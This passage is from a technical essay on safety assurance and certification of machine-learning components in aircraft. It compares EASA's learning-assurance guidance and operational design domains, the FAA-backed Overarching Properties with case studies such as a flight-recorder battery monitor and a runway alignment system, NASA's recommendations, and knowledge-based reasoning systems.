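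The specification concentrates on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. The developers of a pedestrian detector therefore still have to decide how many misses are tolerable, for which groups of people and at what distance, and then defend those numbers. ISO does not seem close to publishing more specific rules. It had registered a proposal for a second part, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2: General requirements*, but changed its status to abandoned (code 00.98) on 16 March 2026.

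## The European proposals: a declared operating domain and an assured learning process

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, has drafted guidance that is more detailed than ISO's guidance for road vehicles. Applicants would have to declare the conditions in which a learned model must work, and meet objectives at each step from the system's requirements to the installed model.

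EASA calls the work at these steps learning assurance. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, developers must show, with adequate confidence, that they have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The result must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise, and be robust.

They must assure the ML constituent, which is one or more models together with the processing that prepares their inputs and interprets their outputs. Faults can arise where the models meet this processing. The near collision that Bak and Tran blamed on an angle jumping from −180 to +180 degrees is probably an example, since encoding the angle differently could have avoided the jump.

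EASA intends to start by accepting only models trained offline on labelled examples, and none at assurance levels A or B. Like the FAA, it does not relax its requirements for a network because the network is a small part of a larger system. It also sorts AI systems into numbered levels by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems work with them, and Level 3 covers advanced automation. These levels are separate from assurance levels A to E.

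### Down and up twice

Engineers usually draw the development of an aircraft system as a V, which descends from requirements to code and climbs back through tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for the learning process, so the diagram becomes a W. The runway detector that failed on wet runways under a low sun can show what each step is for.

The developers first allocate requirements to the constituent. If the system has to guide an aircraft to a landing, the detector may have to locate the runway's corners within a stated error from three kilometres away. The developers also write the ODD and check that all these requirements are correct and complete. They are looking for anything people intended but left out of the requirements. For instance, every pilot may take wet runways for granted, so nobody mentions them to the engineers.

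In data management, the developers turn the requirements into rules about which conditions the images must show, how many images of each condition are needed, and how accurate the labels must be. They check the collected images against these rules and divide them into separate sets for training, tuning and testing. The check should reveal that there are no images of wet runways, or that annotators drew the runway corners in the wrong place. It will reveal a missing combination, such as a wet runway in low sun, only if the rules require that combination.

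Developers choose a model, a loss function and performance measures for training, and a poor choice can make the training program optimise something other than the intent. If the loss function scores a misplaced corner by its distance in pixels, an error at long range adds very little to the loss, even though one pixel there may correspond to many metres. EASA wants developers to document the whole process from raw data to finished model. The record helps an engineer who later finds odd behaviour to work out which data and settings caused it, though it can't prevent a poor choice.

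The developers then verify the trained model on images they kept out of training. They measure its accuracy, estimate how well it generalises, and disturb its inputs slightly to see whether the output stays stable. They want to catch a model that fits its examples for the wrong reasons, like the classifier that recognised bears by the snow, so this step depends heavily on how independently they collected the test data.

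Up to this point the model has run on powerful computers on the ground. Implementation converts it into software or hardware for the aircraft, often with less memory and less precise arithmetic, and the conversion can change what the model does. If a collision avoidance network produces scores between 0 and 1,000 and engineers store each score in 8 bits, only 256 values are available, about 3.9 apart. Scores of 10.0 for a left turn and 10.2 for a right turn both become 11.8, so the scores no longer show which turn is better.

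To catch such changes, the developers also verify the implemented model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, existing software and hardware standards are not enough for this, because engineers can judge how faithful the implemented model is to the trained one only after integrating it. If the processor later changes, engineers must repeat that judgment, and the applicant must work out which objectives to meet again.

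Finally, the developers test the whole system against its requirements. This is the step for finding faults like the collisions that Bak and Tran found in their closed-loop analysis and the misses that SMIRK's monitor added.

At every step, the developers compare their work with something that people wrote earlier. The W therefore depends on the initial system requirements as much as AMLAS does, and a gap in those requirements can go unnoticed through all the later checks.

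### A trace that leads to the data

A reviewer can't trace a requirement into a network's weights, so EASA's guidance calls for tracing it to the data instead. The trace starts from the operational domain (OD), the set of conditions in which the whole system should work, and continues through the constituent's operational design domain (ODD) to the data sets. (Car makers use "ODD" for the conditions of the whole system.) If the OD includes wet runways, the ODD has to list them, the data requirements have to call for them, and a reviewer can count the images of wet runways in the data sets.

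This recovers part of what traceability is for, because a reviewer can find a requirement that has no data behind it.

The trace works less well in the opposite direction, from data back to requirements. Unlike untraced code, data outside the declared conditions may be harmless, and Werner notes that training on a wider range than the system needs can make a model more accurate and stable. Unintended behaviour in a network has no specific line of code that a reviewer could question, and it can arise even when every training image is good and traces to a requirement.

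Requirements take the form "for every x in D: P(x, f(x))". Declaring an ODD defines D, but it doesn't establish that P expresses the intent or that f satisfies P. Even D may be wrong, since the people who write it can leave out a condition that matters. EASA anticipates that subject-matter experts will review D for such omissions, and it is hard to think of a better check.

### From a concept of operations to a network's domain

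EASA sets objectives but doesn't specify methods for meeting them. Werner's master's thesis at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025), develops a method for the early steps. Werner and five co-authors published a revised version in 2026. They apply it to pyCASX, an open-source collision avoidance system with two learned constituents, HCAS for horizontal advisories and VCAS for vertical ones. Both replace large decision tables with neural networks, as in ACAS Xu.

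The method starts with a concept of operations, which describes the system from its users' point of view. pyCASX is a last resort against mid-air collisions in class C airspace. Both aircraft broadcast their position and speed over a radio system called ADS-B. If they are on a collision course, pyCASX recommends a manoeuvre to the pilot, who judges whether it is safe before carrying it out.

The researchers derived the OD from this description, using a six-layer checklist adapted from automated driving. The OD is a table of attributes with included or excluded ranges. It includes altitudes from 10,000 to 66,000 feet, airspeeds up to 600 knots, a radio range of at least 20 nautical miles, and traffic of up to 0.06 aircraft per square nautical mile. It excludes adverse weather. Under the researchers' definition, nobody may operate the system in an excluded condition, so a crew would have to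 switch off its collision avoidance in bad weather, which is surely not the intent.

Functional decomposition then divides the system's job into detecting other aircraft, choosing an advisory and presenting it to the pilot. The networks only calculate the best advisory, and conventional components do the rest. The networks' ODDs do not include the limit on traffic density, because each network considers one intruder at a time and a conventional component chooses between the resulting advisories.

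In the thesis, Werner allocates three requirements to each constituent: it must give the same advisory as the table, never perform worse than the table, and fit on avionics hardware. To meet the first requirement, the constituent rounds every input to the nearest table entry before using the network. That leaves a finite number of cases, so the developers can check all of them and cover the network's errors with a small safety net, like the one in Damour and colleagues' hybrid design. Rounding removes any doubt about what the network does between entries, but it also gives up the smooth behaviour that sometimes made the ACAS Xu networks better than their table.

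The last step is the ODD of each constituent. The researchers drop what a network doesn't need, such as absolute altitude, and convert other attributes into the quantities that it uses. For HCAS, they need the greatest distance at which an intruder can matter. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 600 knots, with 60 seconds to go, are

(600 + 600) knots × 60 s = 20 nautical miles ≈ 122,000 feet

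apart. For VCAS, an aircraft climbing at 5,000 feet per minute and another descending at the same rate close a gap of 10,000 feet in that time. This is traceability in the ordinary sense. If the designers later allow 700 knots, a reviewer can see that the distance in the ODD must grow by a sixth, and that the data have to cover the additional range.

The table below compares some of HCAS's parameters with an ODD that MLEAP, an EASA research project on approving machine-learning applications, defined for ACAS Xu. The last column gives the ranges in the data behind the original HCAS.

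| Parameter | HCAS ODD | MLEAP's ODD | Original HCAS data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 0 to 122,000 ft | 499 to 185,318 ft | 0 to 50,000 ft |
| Ownship's speed | 0 to 600 knots | 30 to 711 knots | 118 knots only |
| Intruder's speed | 0 to 600 knots | 0 to 711 knots | 110 knots only |
| Time to loss of separation | 0 to 60 s | 0 to 101 s | 0 to 80 s |
| Turn rate that the ownship can achieve | At least 3° per second | Not listed | Not listed |
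| Pilot's reaction time | 0 s | Not listed | Not listed |

MLEAP's ODD consists of six ranges. The published table for HCAS has 18 attributes, with units, sources and a column for distributions. The units are useful because Werner reports MLEAP's speeds inconsistently. A caption gives them in feet per minute, which would limit the aircraft to about 12 knots, while a table in the thesis gives them in feet per second.

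The turn rate best shows why the finer detail matters. Werner computed the advisories for one encounter twice, once for an aircraft that turns as fast as the ODD requires and once for an aircraft that turns more slowly. At some distances where the first aircraft should make a weak right turn, the second should already make a strong one. Both sets of advisories fit MLEAP's six ranges, so a developer could train a network on advisories meant for a different aircraft and still pass a check of the data against those ranges. An in-flight monitor for departures from those ranges wouldn't detect the mismatch either.

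Werner concedes that the attribute is arguably redundant for pyCASX, because whoever computes the decision table has to state the turn rate anyway. He keeps it because most functions have no such simulation, and their developers need the ODD to decide what data to collect.

The steps that examine the sensors and the concepts of the domain add less. They produced only two new kinds of attribute, GPS accuracy and the pilot's reaction time. Werner expects them to find more for a camera-based system, which seems likely. He assumes that GPS has no error and the pilot reacts in zero seconds. However, the concept of operations has the pilot judge each manoeuvre before flying it, which takes time, so the ODD, taken literally, excludes every flight with a human pilot. Because the table states the assumption, a reviewer can at least notice the contradiction.

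The format also treats the attributes as independent, so the domain includes every combination of the permitted values. One such combination is an aeroplane with an airspeed of zero. Another is an aircraft that turns at 3 degrees per second while flying at 600 knots, which takes a sideways acceleration of

1,013 ft/s × 0.0524 rad/s ≈ 53 ft/s², or 1.65 g.

The aircraft would have to bank at almost 60 degrees, far more than an airliner normally does. The same table limits horizontal acceleration to 1.5 g, so if that limit applies to turns, the ODD requires the aircraft to be capable of a turn that the limit rules out. The researchers acknowledge that their format can't express conditions that link several parameters or change over time.

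The method's developers judge that it fully meets 8 of the 11 requirements they drew from EASA's objectives and partly meets the other three. It covers only the early steps of the W-shaped process, and they didn't train a network for the domain they had declared.

### Completeness and generalisation

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that MLEAP studied practical methods and tools for topics including data completeness and generalisation. pyCASX illustrates how both depend on the ODD.

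Developers can call data complete only with respect to a declared domain. The original HCAS data contain a single speed for each aircraft and end at 50,000 feet, so they cover very little of the HCAS ODD. The VCAS data stop at 40 seconds before loss of separation, but the ODD extends to 60. Werner used these data sets only to look for missing attributes. A developer who wanted to train on them would have to compute much more data or declare a smaller domain. Just using ten speeds for each aircraft instead of one would make the HCAS table 100 times as large.

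Declaring a smaller domain may be the honest choice, but it also opens a loophole. Werner finds it unclear whether EASA would let developers write the ODD from data they have already collected. At the extreme, a company could write an ODD that describes its existing data and then adapt the system to that ODD. The data would be complete by construction, even though nobody had asked what the system needs. Werner therefore reads EASA's guidance as requiring developers to derive the ODD from the system's functions and requirements.

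EASA also asks for quantifiable bounds on generalisation. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive tests with theoretical analysis. Applicants will probably rely mostly on the tests, because the classical bound that Delseny and colleagues tried needs far too many examples. A bound from either source holds only for the distribution that the cases came from, which is why EASA wants the ODD to state a distribution for each parameter.

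The reason becomes clear when the mix of conditions changes. Let pₖ be the share of condition k in the tests, qₖ its share in service, and Rₖ the error rate within it. Then the error rate in service is

Σ qₖRₖ ≤ max(qₖ/pₖ) × Σ pₖRₖ.

Suppose 3,000 independent test encounters without an error support an overall error rate of at most 0.1%. If intruders that turn sharply make up 1% of the tests but 6% of encounters in service, the largest ratio of service share to test share is 6, and the bound rises to 0.6%. If a condition never occurred in the tests, its test share pₖ is zero and there is no bound.

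Werner criticises MLEAP's ODD for lacking distributions, but the HCAS table gives a distribution for only 7 of its 18 attributes, all of them constants. The researchers leave the others open until developers have collected the data. A distribution taken from that data may differ from what the aircraft will meet, so somebody still has to estimate the traffic in class C airspace independently, for instance from radar records.

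### Drafts and dates

EASA has no binding rules for machine learning yet. Its main guidance, Issue 02 of its Concept Paper (March 2024), covers Level 1 and Level 2 systems. In the foreword, EASA describes the objectives as usable but not definitive. It can apply them to an individual project through a Certification Review Item, which serves much the same purpose as an FAA issue paper.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposal sets out general specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to the comments by 10 September, according to AVweb. EASA plans a further proposal that would apply the general specifications to individual areas of aviation.

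EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. EASA says the new issue adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error) and symbolic AI. EASA foresees no further issues of the paper under its current roadmap.

The industry standard ED-324/ARP6983, which is supposed to supply much of the detail, is late. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides by the joint committee, gave June 2026 as the target. A first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee planned another ballot for March 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists ED-324 as a draft and now gives 31 December 2026 as the date. The examples of how to apply the standard, once due in the second quarter of 2026, are now due in June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues had reported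 that EASA was worried that the standard might not be ready in time to support its rulemaking.

The draft that the committee presented in August 2025 applies only to supervised models that don't change in service, and only up to level C. Developers can't use the draft if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on guidance for those levels. The draft also leaves out human factors and information security, on which EUROCAE plans separate reports.

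It is less clear how far EASA has got with approvals. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. A background note in CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, the agency's AI programme manager, spoke of several certification projects, including a system that detects other air traffic. EASA might certify that system early in 2026, and it would undergo continuous safety assessment in service. EASA's September 2026 conference paper lists the agency's recent work on AI but doesn't mention an approved system. The omission is weak evidence either way, because the list covers guidance, rulemaking and research.

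### Process against product

A more basic objection, from the FAA, is that ED-324/ARP6983 puts the development process ahead of the deployed model. One argument for this view is that training usually starts from random weights, so two runs with the same data, settings and reviews can produce networks that behave differently in rare conditions. The documents for both would be nearly identical, and only tests on the networks themselves could show that one of them, for example, fails to detect wet runways.

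According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the committee argues that a systematic process limits development errors and unintended behaviour, and that the rigour of the process increases with the severity of a failure's effects. The committee also rejects the idea that the draft neglects performance, and even treats safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at agreed thresholds. That claim is too strong, because SMIRK met its overall threshold for missed pedestrians but missed one pedestrian far too often.

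A better argument for process evidence is that test results are hard to interpret without it. For example, the runway-sign reader's developers corrected their model after it failed on some of the same images used to calculate its final score. A regulator who saw only the final network and its score could not tell that this had happened, and would trust the score too much. EASA similarly argues that a model's behaviour is inseparable from the data and learning process that produced it.

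Evidence about the development process can cast doubt on a test result more easily than it can replace one. Werner makes the usual assumption that a stricter process leaves fewer errors, but he leaves open whether this holds for EASA's version of assurance. In EASA's W-shaped process, reviewers can read the requirements, the data and the test results, but they can see very little of how training turns the data into weights, which is where much of the unintended behaviour arises.

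The two sides are closer than the objection suggests. The FAA's list of six characteristics includes the completeness of the modelling data, which nobody can judge from the deployed network alone. How much the rest of the process matters depends on the function. If a network imitates a table, developers can check its output against every entry, and a regulator could accept the result without knowing much about the training. The test images for a runway detector are only a sample, and their value depends on who chose them, when, and whether the developers had already seen the results.

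The disagreement matters to manufacturers mostly because of cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, warn that companies may have to certify the same system twice, which could make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. They want the two authorities to run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the aviation safety agreement between the US and the EU. Until then, they advise companies to prepare evidence that would satisfy the stricter authority on each point.

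## Assurance argued from intent: two aircraft studies

The FAA objects to the emphasis on process in ED-324/ARP6983 and has sponsored work on an approach that prescribes no development steps. An applicant would argue that the finished product has three qualities, known as the Overarching Properties. The work began with an FAA workshop in December 2015, and a group from government and industry settled the current wording of the properties in April 2019. The properties are not official guidance. Their developers want them to be an alternative to standards such as DO-178C, which companies could keep using.

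### Three properties in place of prescribed steps

Holloway (2019), in *Understanding the Overarching Properties*, sets out the three statements:

- A product has Intent if "the defined intended behavior is correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior".
- It has Correctness if, "under foreseeable operating conditions", the implementation "is correct with respect to its defined intended behavior".
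- It has Innocuity if every element of the product "that is not required by the defined intended behavior has no unacceptable impact".

The desired behaviour consists of the needs and constraints stakeholders express, including those from regulations and the safety assessment. The defined intended behaviour is the record of these, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it compromises the safety assessment. Intent is therefore close to validation and Correctness to verification, but the group avoided both words because people tend to ignore a written definition of a term they think they know.

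Six things have to exist before anyone can show that a product has the properties. Holloway calls them requisites: the defined intended behaviour, defined failure conditions, a record of the safety assessment, a record of the foreseeable operating conditions, the implementation itself, and assurance levels based on the failure conditions. Eight constraints then limit what counts as a legitimate demonstration:

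- Developers define a process for ensuring the properties and follow it.
- The means of showing Intent match the assurance level.
- Developers set criteria for their artefacts, such as documents and test results, and show that the artefacts meet them individually and together.
- They keep all artefacts under configuration management and change control.
- If they break the design down into tiers, they define how they will show that the tiers are correct, and then do so.
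- The implementation works correctly in the integrated system or a representative environment.
- The design and manufacturing data are good enough to produce consistent copies and keep them airworthy.
- The safety assessment covers all of the implementation.

The constraint on tiers helps neural networks most. Correctness depends only on how the product, the bottom tier, compares with the recorded intent, the top tier. A developer who goes straight from requirements to a trained network therefore has no tiers in between to justify. But the developer then has to show directly that the network meets the requirements, and Holloway writes that nobody has a trustworthy way to do this except in unrealistically simple cases.

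The text also contains two assumptions, which applicants need only state. One is that performing the safety assessment falls outside the properties. The other is that stakeholders know enough to express the desired behaviour. This second assumption is reasonable for a thrust reverser but not for a pedestrian detector, because pedestrians are so hard to define. An applicant could state it, argue flawlessly from it, and never deal with the hardest problem in specifying perception. Holloway notes that the group could turn the assumption into a constraint if experience contradicted it, and camera-based systems seem a good reason to do so.

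The approach also assumes that the three properties are sufficient, so that no product could have all of them and still deserve rejection. By 2019 nobody had met the group's challenge to find a counterexample. This gives the assumption only limited support, because the desired behaviour includes everything that safety engineers and regulators need, and the group could therefore classify almost any proposed flaw as a failure of Intent. The practical question is whether an applicant can show that a real product has the properties.

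### Backup power for a flight recorder

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023), mostly from GE, tried this for the FAA in *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*. They used a Recorder Independent Power Supply, which keeps the flight data recorder running for ten minutes when an aircraft loses its normal power, and added a battery health monitor with two neural networks. One estimates the state of charge, the share of the battery's charge that remains in the current cycle. The other estimates the state of health, the battery's present capacity as a share of its capacity when new. The monitor triggers a recharge when the charge falls to 30% and signals that the battery needs replacing when the health falls below 70%. It is meant to avoid unnecessary charging cycles and lengthen the time between maintenance visits.

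The hazard assessment found two failure conditions: the unit cannot provide backup power, or it provides it when it isn't needed. Both are minor, so the assurance level is D. A network could contribute to the first by overestimating charge or health.

The engineers wrote 20 system requirements, none of which mentions a neural network. The decision to use networks appears only in the more detailed software requirements. These give the recharge threshold a tolerance of 3% and the replacement threshold 1%. They also set input ranges, such as −15 to 55 °C for temperature and 0 to 40 volts for the battery, and require the monitor to report a failure when a reading is outside its range. While developing the networks, the engineers found that they also needed requirements on the data, because gaps in the training data could make the estimates less accurate.

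The data came from a NASA laboratory, which had charged and discharged four lithium-ion cells until they lost 30% of their capacity. The researchers trained the health network on three cells and tested it on the fourth, and they trained the charge network on one cell and tested it on the other three. Although each cell supplied many measurements, the charge network's test covered only three independent examples of a battery. Even if its estimates were good enough for all three, then at 95% confidence it could still fail on up to 63% of such cells.

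### The argument for each property

Paul and colleagues support each property with a set of premises, and each premise needs its own evidence. The table lists the premises they applied to the charge network at level D.

| Property | Premises | Proposed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The requirements cover all the stakeholders' constraints; somebody can verify them; the design deals with abnormal inputs | Reviews of the requirements, the verification plan and the design documents |
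| Correctness | The qualification data represent the foreseeable operating conditions; the component meets its requirements; it handles abnormal inputs correctly | A review of the data, test results and robustness tests |
| Innocuity | The safety assessment identifies every harmful failure mode; the requirements mitigate all of them | Reviews of the safety assessment and the requirements |

Paul and colleagues left out the premises that the training data contain no malicious samples and that the developers trained the model on the intended data. They treat training data as roughly equivalent to low-level requirements, and DO-178C does not require review of low-level requirements at level D.

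The table lists proposed evidence. It describes what reviewers and testers would do, and the researchers marked goals as incomplete in their diagrams where they had not generated the evidence. The published requirements contain an example of what an Intent review would have to catch. The requirement for the "No Fault" signal requires the unit to set the "RIPS Active" signal, which another requirement uses to show that the unit is supplying power. A product that followed the text exactly would have Correctness but not Intent.

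The input ranges are a less obvious problem. The laboratory charged its cells to at most 4.2 volts, but the monitor accepts any reading up to 40 volts as normal. An aircraft unit would probably connect several cells in series, which would explain the wider range. But unless the software converts the readings to single-cell voltages, the input check would let through values unlike anything in the training data. Paul and colleagues themselves conclude that decisions on such inputs should never be left to the network.

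It is also unclear whether the two thresholds guarantee ten minutes of recording. With the tolerances, the monitor could wait until the charge is 27% and leave a battery in service until its health is 69%. The battery would then hold

0.27 × 0.69 ≈ 0.186,

or about 19% of its original capacity. One of the laboratory's 2 Ah cells, discharging at 2 amps, would last about 11 minutes. At 3 amps it would last about seven and a half. None of the 20 system requirements gives the battery's capacity or the recorder's consumption, so a reviewer could not tell from them whether the thresholds are right. Making the networks more accurate would not answer the question either.

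For Correctness, the hardest premise to establish concerns the qualification data. Paul and colleagues concede that this premise may be impossible to guarantee when operating conditions vary continuously. The laboratory cells are also a doubtful stand-in for a backup battery, because they were discharged repeatedly and a backup battery would sit idle for most of its life. The study describes the tests as being at room temperature in one place and at different temperatures in another. A reviewer would have to settle which is right before accepting the data for a monitor that must work at −15 °C.

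### A part that nobody can point to

In conventional software, Innocuity mostly concerns code that isn't required. If developers reuse a library of ten functions but the product needs only six, they can find the other four and show that the product never calls them or that they do no harm. In a neural network, the same weights produce both wanted and unwanted outputs, so nobody can point to the part that isn't required.

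Paul and colleagues therefore argue by contradiction. If the safety assessment has identified every harmful failure mode, the requirements mitigate all of them, and the component meets its requirements, then no part of the component can have an unacceptable impact. The reasoning is valid, but it makes Innocuity depend on Correctness and on a complete list of failure modes. Paul and colleagues propose a reviewer's confirmation as evidence that the list is complete.

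Engineers can complete the list of failures more easily if they describe each failure by the system's output instead of its cause. The battery monitor's recharge command and its maintenance signal can each be missing when needed or present when not needed. These four cases cover every wrong output at any one moment, whatever happens inside the networks. Engineers would also have to consider sequences, such as a recharge command that switches on and off every second.

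Mitigating the failures is harder than listing them this way. To catch a missing recharge command, the unit needs another way to detect a low battery.

Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, encountered this problem with a hypothetical level A function that aligns an aircraft with the runway's centreline after touchdown. Three cameras supply images to three separate subsystems, each with a neural network that estimates the aircraft's heading and its sideways distance from the centreline. The flight management system uses the estimates to steer. The researchers concede that a network may always receive a legitimate image unlike its training images and give a wrong estimate, and that requirements on the network cannot prevent this. They therefore changed the Innocuity argument so that requirements on downstream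 equipment can also mitigate a failure. The flight management system must announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for ten consecutive cycles.

Like the runway-sign reader's monitor, this requirement catches only mistakes that the networks do not share. The study considers one trained model, whose error score is 15.7 on night images and 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. If all three subsystems use this model, they could agree on a wrong position at night. The training images came from a simulated camera on the right wing, whereas the design has cameras on the nose and both wings. The researchers admit in a footnote that it is hard to prove that a list of possible failure conditions is complete.

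More promisingly, the flight management system combines the networks' estimates with data from other sensors, which may not fail in the same conditions. Another FAA research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), examines this general kind of protection and covers work from September 2021 to September 2024. It evaluates planned responses to failures and run-time assurance, in which other equipment monitors a component during operation and limits the harm if it behaves incorrectly. It recommends more research on real-time monitoring, as well as new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

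### Contributions to functions and to failures

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, NASA researchers Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) describe a similar goal without mentioning parts. They ask for assurance that a machine-learnt component makes consistent and correct contributions to system functions, judged against a validated functional intent, and that it does not contribute to aircraft-level failure conditions. The second point covers much of the purpose of Innocuity, and engineers can investigate it without finding a requirement for every weight.

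Each needs separate evidence. A battery monitor that always indicated that the battery needed replacing would never leave a worn one in place, but it would be useless. A monitor with a very low average error could still overestimate the charge on the one flight where the recorder needs the battery.

Agogino and colleagues list evidence from a component's whole life cycle. The table groups their list and applies it to the battery monitor. The examples are illustrative and do not come from NASA.

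| Evidence | Contribution to the intended function | Absence of aircraft-level failures |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the function, safety and the operating environment | The 30% and 70% thresholds follow from ten minutes of recording | A limit on how far the monitor may overestimate the charge |
| The model's performance, complexity and design, and the choice of algorithm | Reasons for choosing a network with 25 inputs | The largest overestimate, as well as the average error |
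| Performance during training, after training and as executable code | Estimates stay within tolerance at all three stages | Converting the model to C code causes no new overestimates |
| Integration into the component and the larger system | The recharge command reaches the charger | A fault in the monitor cannot cut off the recorder's power |
| Verification and validation of all the above | Tests cover the declared range of temperatures | Formal analysis of harmful outputs between the tested points |

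The evidence also has to support claims that the model generalises to new inputs and stays reliable when inputs are disturbed or unexpected, and that its data are at least representative, relevant, complete and accurate. The recommendations cover only networks that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze.

Agogino and colleagues do not consider how much evidence is enough at each assurance level, so an applicant could supply some under every heading without knowing whether it was sufficient. Similarly, the Overarching Properties require the means of showing Intent to match the assurance level but do not specify those means. NASA's phrase "validated functional intent" at least makes validation part of the claim, whereas the Overarching Properties assume that stakeholders can express what they want.

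### Lights that the aircraft has to recognise

*ML meets aerospace* (Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, 2024) applies the Overarching Properties and EASA's guidance to a system called ADIMA. In many aircraft, several systems share the same computers, and somebody may connect a device to the wrong port. ADIMA identifies what is connected to each port without extra hardware. The proof of concept used LEDs, because LEDs of different colours need different voltages to carry the same current.

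When the platform starts, ADIMA scans each port. An autoencoder, a type of network SMIRK also used to reject unfamiliar pictures, tries to reconstruct the measurements. If the reconstruction error is small enough, a second network identifies the device and the platform gives it a suitable task, such as lighting the cabin (level D) or providing emergency lighting (level A). According to the safety assessment, the consequences of a mistake can vary widely.

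| Failure | Consequence | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| ADIMA confuses the colours of two LEDs | Inconvenience | No safety effect |
| It takes a healthy LED for a broken one | Early maintenance | Minor |
| It takes a broken LED for a healthy one | The light stays dark and nobody knows | Major |
| It detects no devices at all | All the emergency lighting fails | Hazardous |
| It takes another device for an LED | Possible fire | Catastrophic |

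In an overall accuracy figure, a confused colour and a possible fire would each count as one error. The assessment does not limit the risk of fire to emergency lighting, so level D seems too low for cabin lighting as well, unless other equipment prevents the fire.

EASA's guidance mainly helped Luettig and colleagues judge whether they had developed the system properly. They report that they complied with its development process and met key objectives, although many objectives did not apply because EASA had designed them around human users. The Overarching Properties led them to ask how their argument could be wrong, and they found several defeaters in the machine-learning technology. This suggests that the two approaches work better together than either alone. However, it is only one case study, and Daw had already published work on the Overarching Properties.

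Neither approach settled how to validate intent. Luettig and colleagues list this as an open research question, along with how to validate requirements made of data, how much verification is enough and how to mitigate unintended behaviour. ADIMA shows why validating intent is difficult. The intent is to power only suitable devices, but the networks compare electrical measurements with reference values from a laboratory. An unsuitable motor or sensor with similar values could pass, and nobody can measure every device that a mechanic might connect by mistake.

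The error threshold alone cannot resolve this. An ageing LED may produce unfamiliar measurements, so a strict threshold could reject working emergency lights, while a loose one could accept something that catches fire. Luettig and colleagues rely on the architecture for protection, with redundant and dissimilar parts for emergency lighting. The acceptable number of rejected lights per fire prevented cannot be determined from the laboratory data, so someone still has to decide it.

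### Whether reviewers would agree

Critics of the Overarching Properties worry that two reviewers could read the same argument and reach different decisions. According to Patmos' *Overarching Properties*, a web page from an engineering consultancy, participants at the first public workshop in 2016 were concerned about training, consistency, oversight and acceptance by other authorities. The working group spent most of the next two years trying to write criteria to make decisions more uniform. In 2018, European case studies showed deficiencies in those criteria, and the group turned to explicit arguments instead. Holloway acknowledged a year later that evaluating arguments takes training and experience and is not foolproof, and that it was too soon to know whether the approach would work.

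Both level D teams worked from DO-178C but treated training data differently. Paul and colleagues likened it to low-level requirements and concluded that nobody had to review it for malicious samples. Dmitriev and colleagues, who developed the runway-sign reader, counted their training images as high-level requirements and had colleagues check them. A reviewer could accept either approach, and which one a team chooses determines whether anyone independently examines the data that shape the network's behaviour.

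But this example also supports the usual reply that prescriptive standards leave plenty to judgement too. DO-178C did not prevent the two teams from disagreeing, and a reviewer with a checklist still has to decide whether a set of requirements is complete. Holloway adds that nobody has proved existing standards sufficient in the abstract either, although they have a long and impressive safety record. *From Skepticism to Understanding* treats as misconceptions the claims that the properties are too abstract to be practical and that they have to fit compliance by checklist. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) gives reviewers guidance on building and judging these arguments.

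The reply is persuasive about conventional software, where reviewers can draw on decades of shared practice, but arguments about neural networks have no such history. Paul and colleagues took their standards of evidence largely from DO-178C. They want to reduce this dependence, but removing it would also remove much of what reviewers currently have in common.

An explicit argument makes disagreements easier to locate. A reviewer who thinks someone should examine the training data can point to the premise that Paul and colleagues left out, and the applicant can restore it. Ready-made argument patterns like those in AMLAS could also reduce the variation between applicants. The FAA could measure the remaining disagreement by giving several reviewers the same argument, with a few deliberate faults, and comparing their decisions. The recorder study's "No Fault" requirement would be a good one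 to include.

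## Symbolic AI: a reasoning system for crews

Every part of a knowledge-based system is a statement that someone wrote and a reviewer can read, unlike the weights of a neural network, so such a system ought to reflect its developers' intent better. De Grancey and Audouy (2023), in *Towards the Deployment of Knowledge Based Systems in Safety-Critical Systems*, describe one they developed at Thales, the French avionics and defence company, to help flight crews make decisions. It gave the expected answers in their tests, but they concluded that it was not ready for use in an aircraft.

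### One rule, two facts and a contradiction

Knowledge-based systems store general knowledge separately from facts about the current situation. The general knowledge, called the TBox, defines concepts such as "airport" and "runway" and states rules about them. The facts, called the ABox, include details such as the aircraft's destination airport. Together, the TBox and ABox form an ontology. A reasoner, a general-purpose program with no built-in knowledge of aviation, derives what follows from the ontology and checks it for contradictions.

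Suppose a flight is on its way to Lyon, and the ontology contains one rule and two facts:

- No landing airport is out of range.
- Lyon is the landing airport.
- Lyon is out of range.

In description logic, the family of logics behind the standard ontology language OWL, these become

LandingAirport ⊓ OutOfRange ⊑ ⊥,  LandingAirport(Lyon),  OutOfRange(Lyon).

The symbol ⊓ means "and", ⊑ means "is contained in", and ⊥ is the empty concept, to which nothing can belong. The two facts place Lyon in the concept "LandingAirport ⊓ OutOfRange". The rule makes that concept empty, so the three statements can't all be true.

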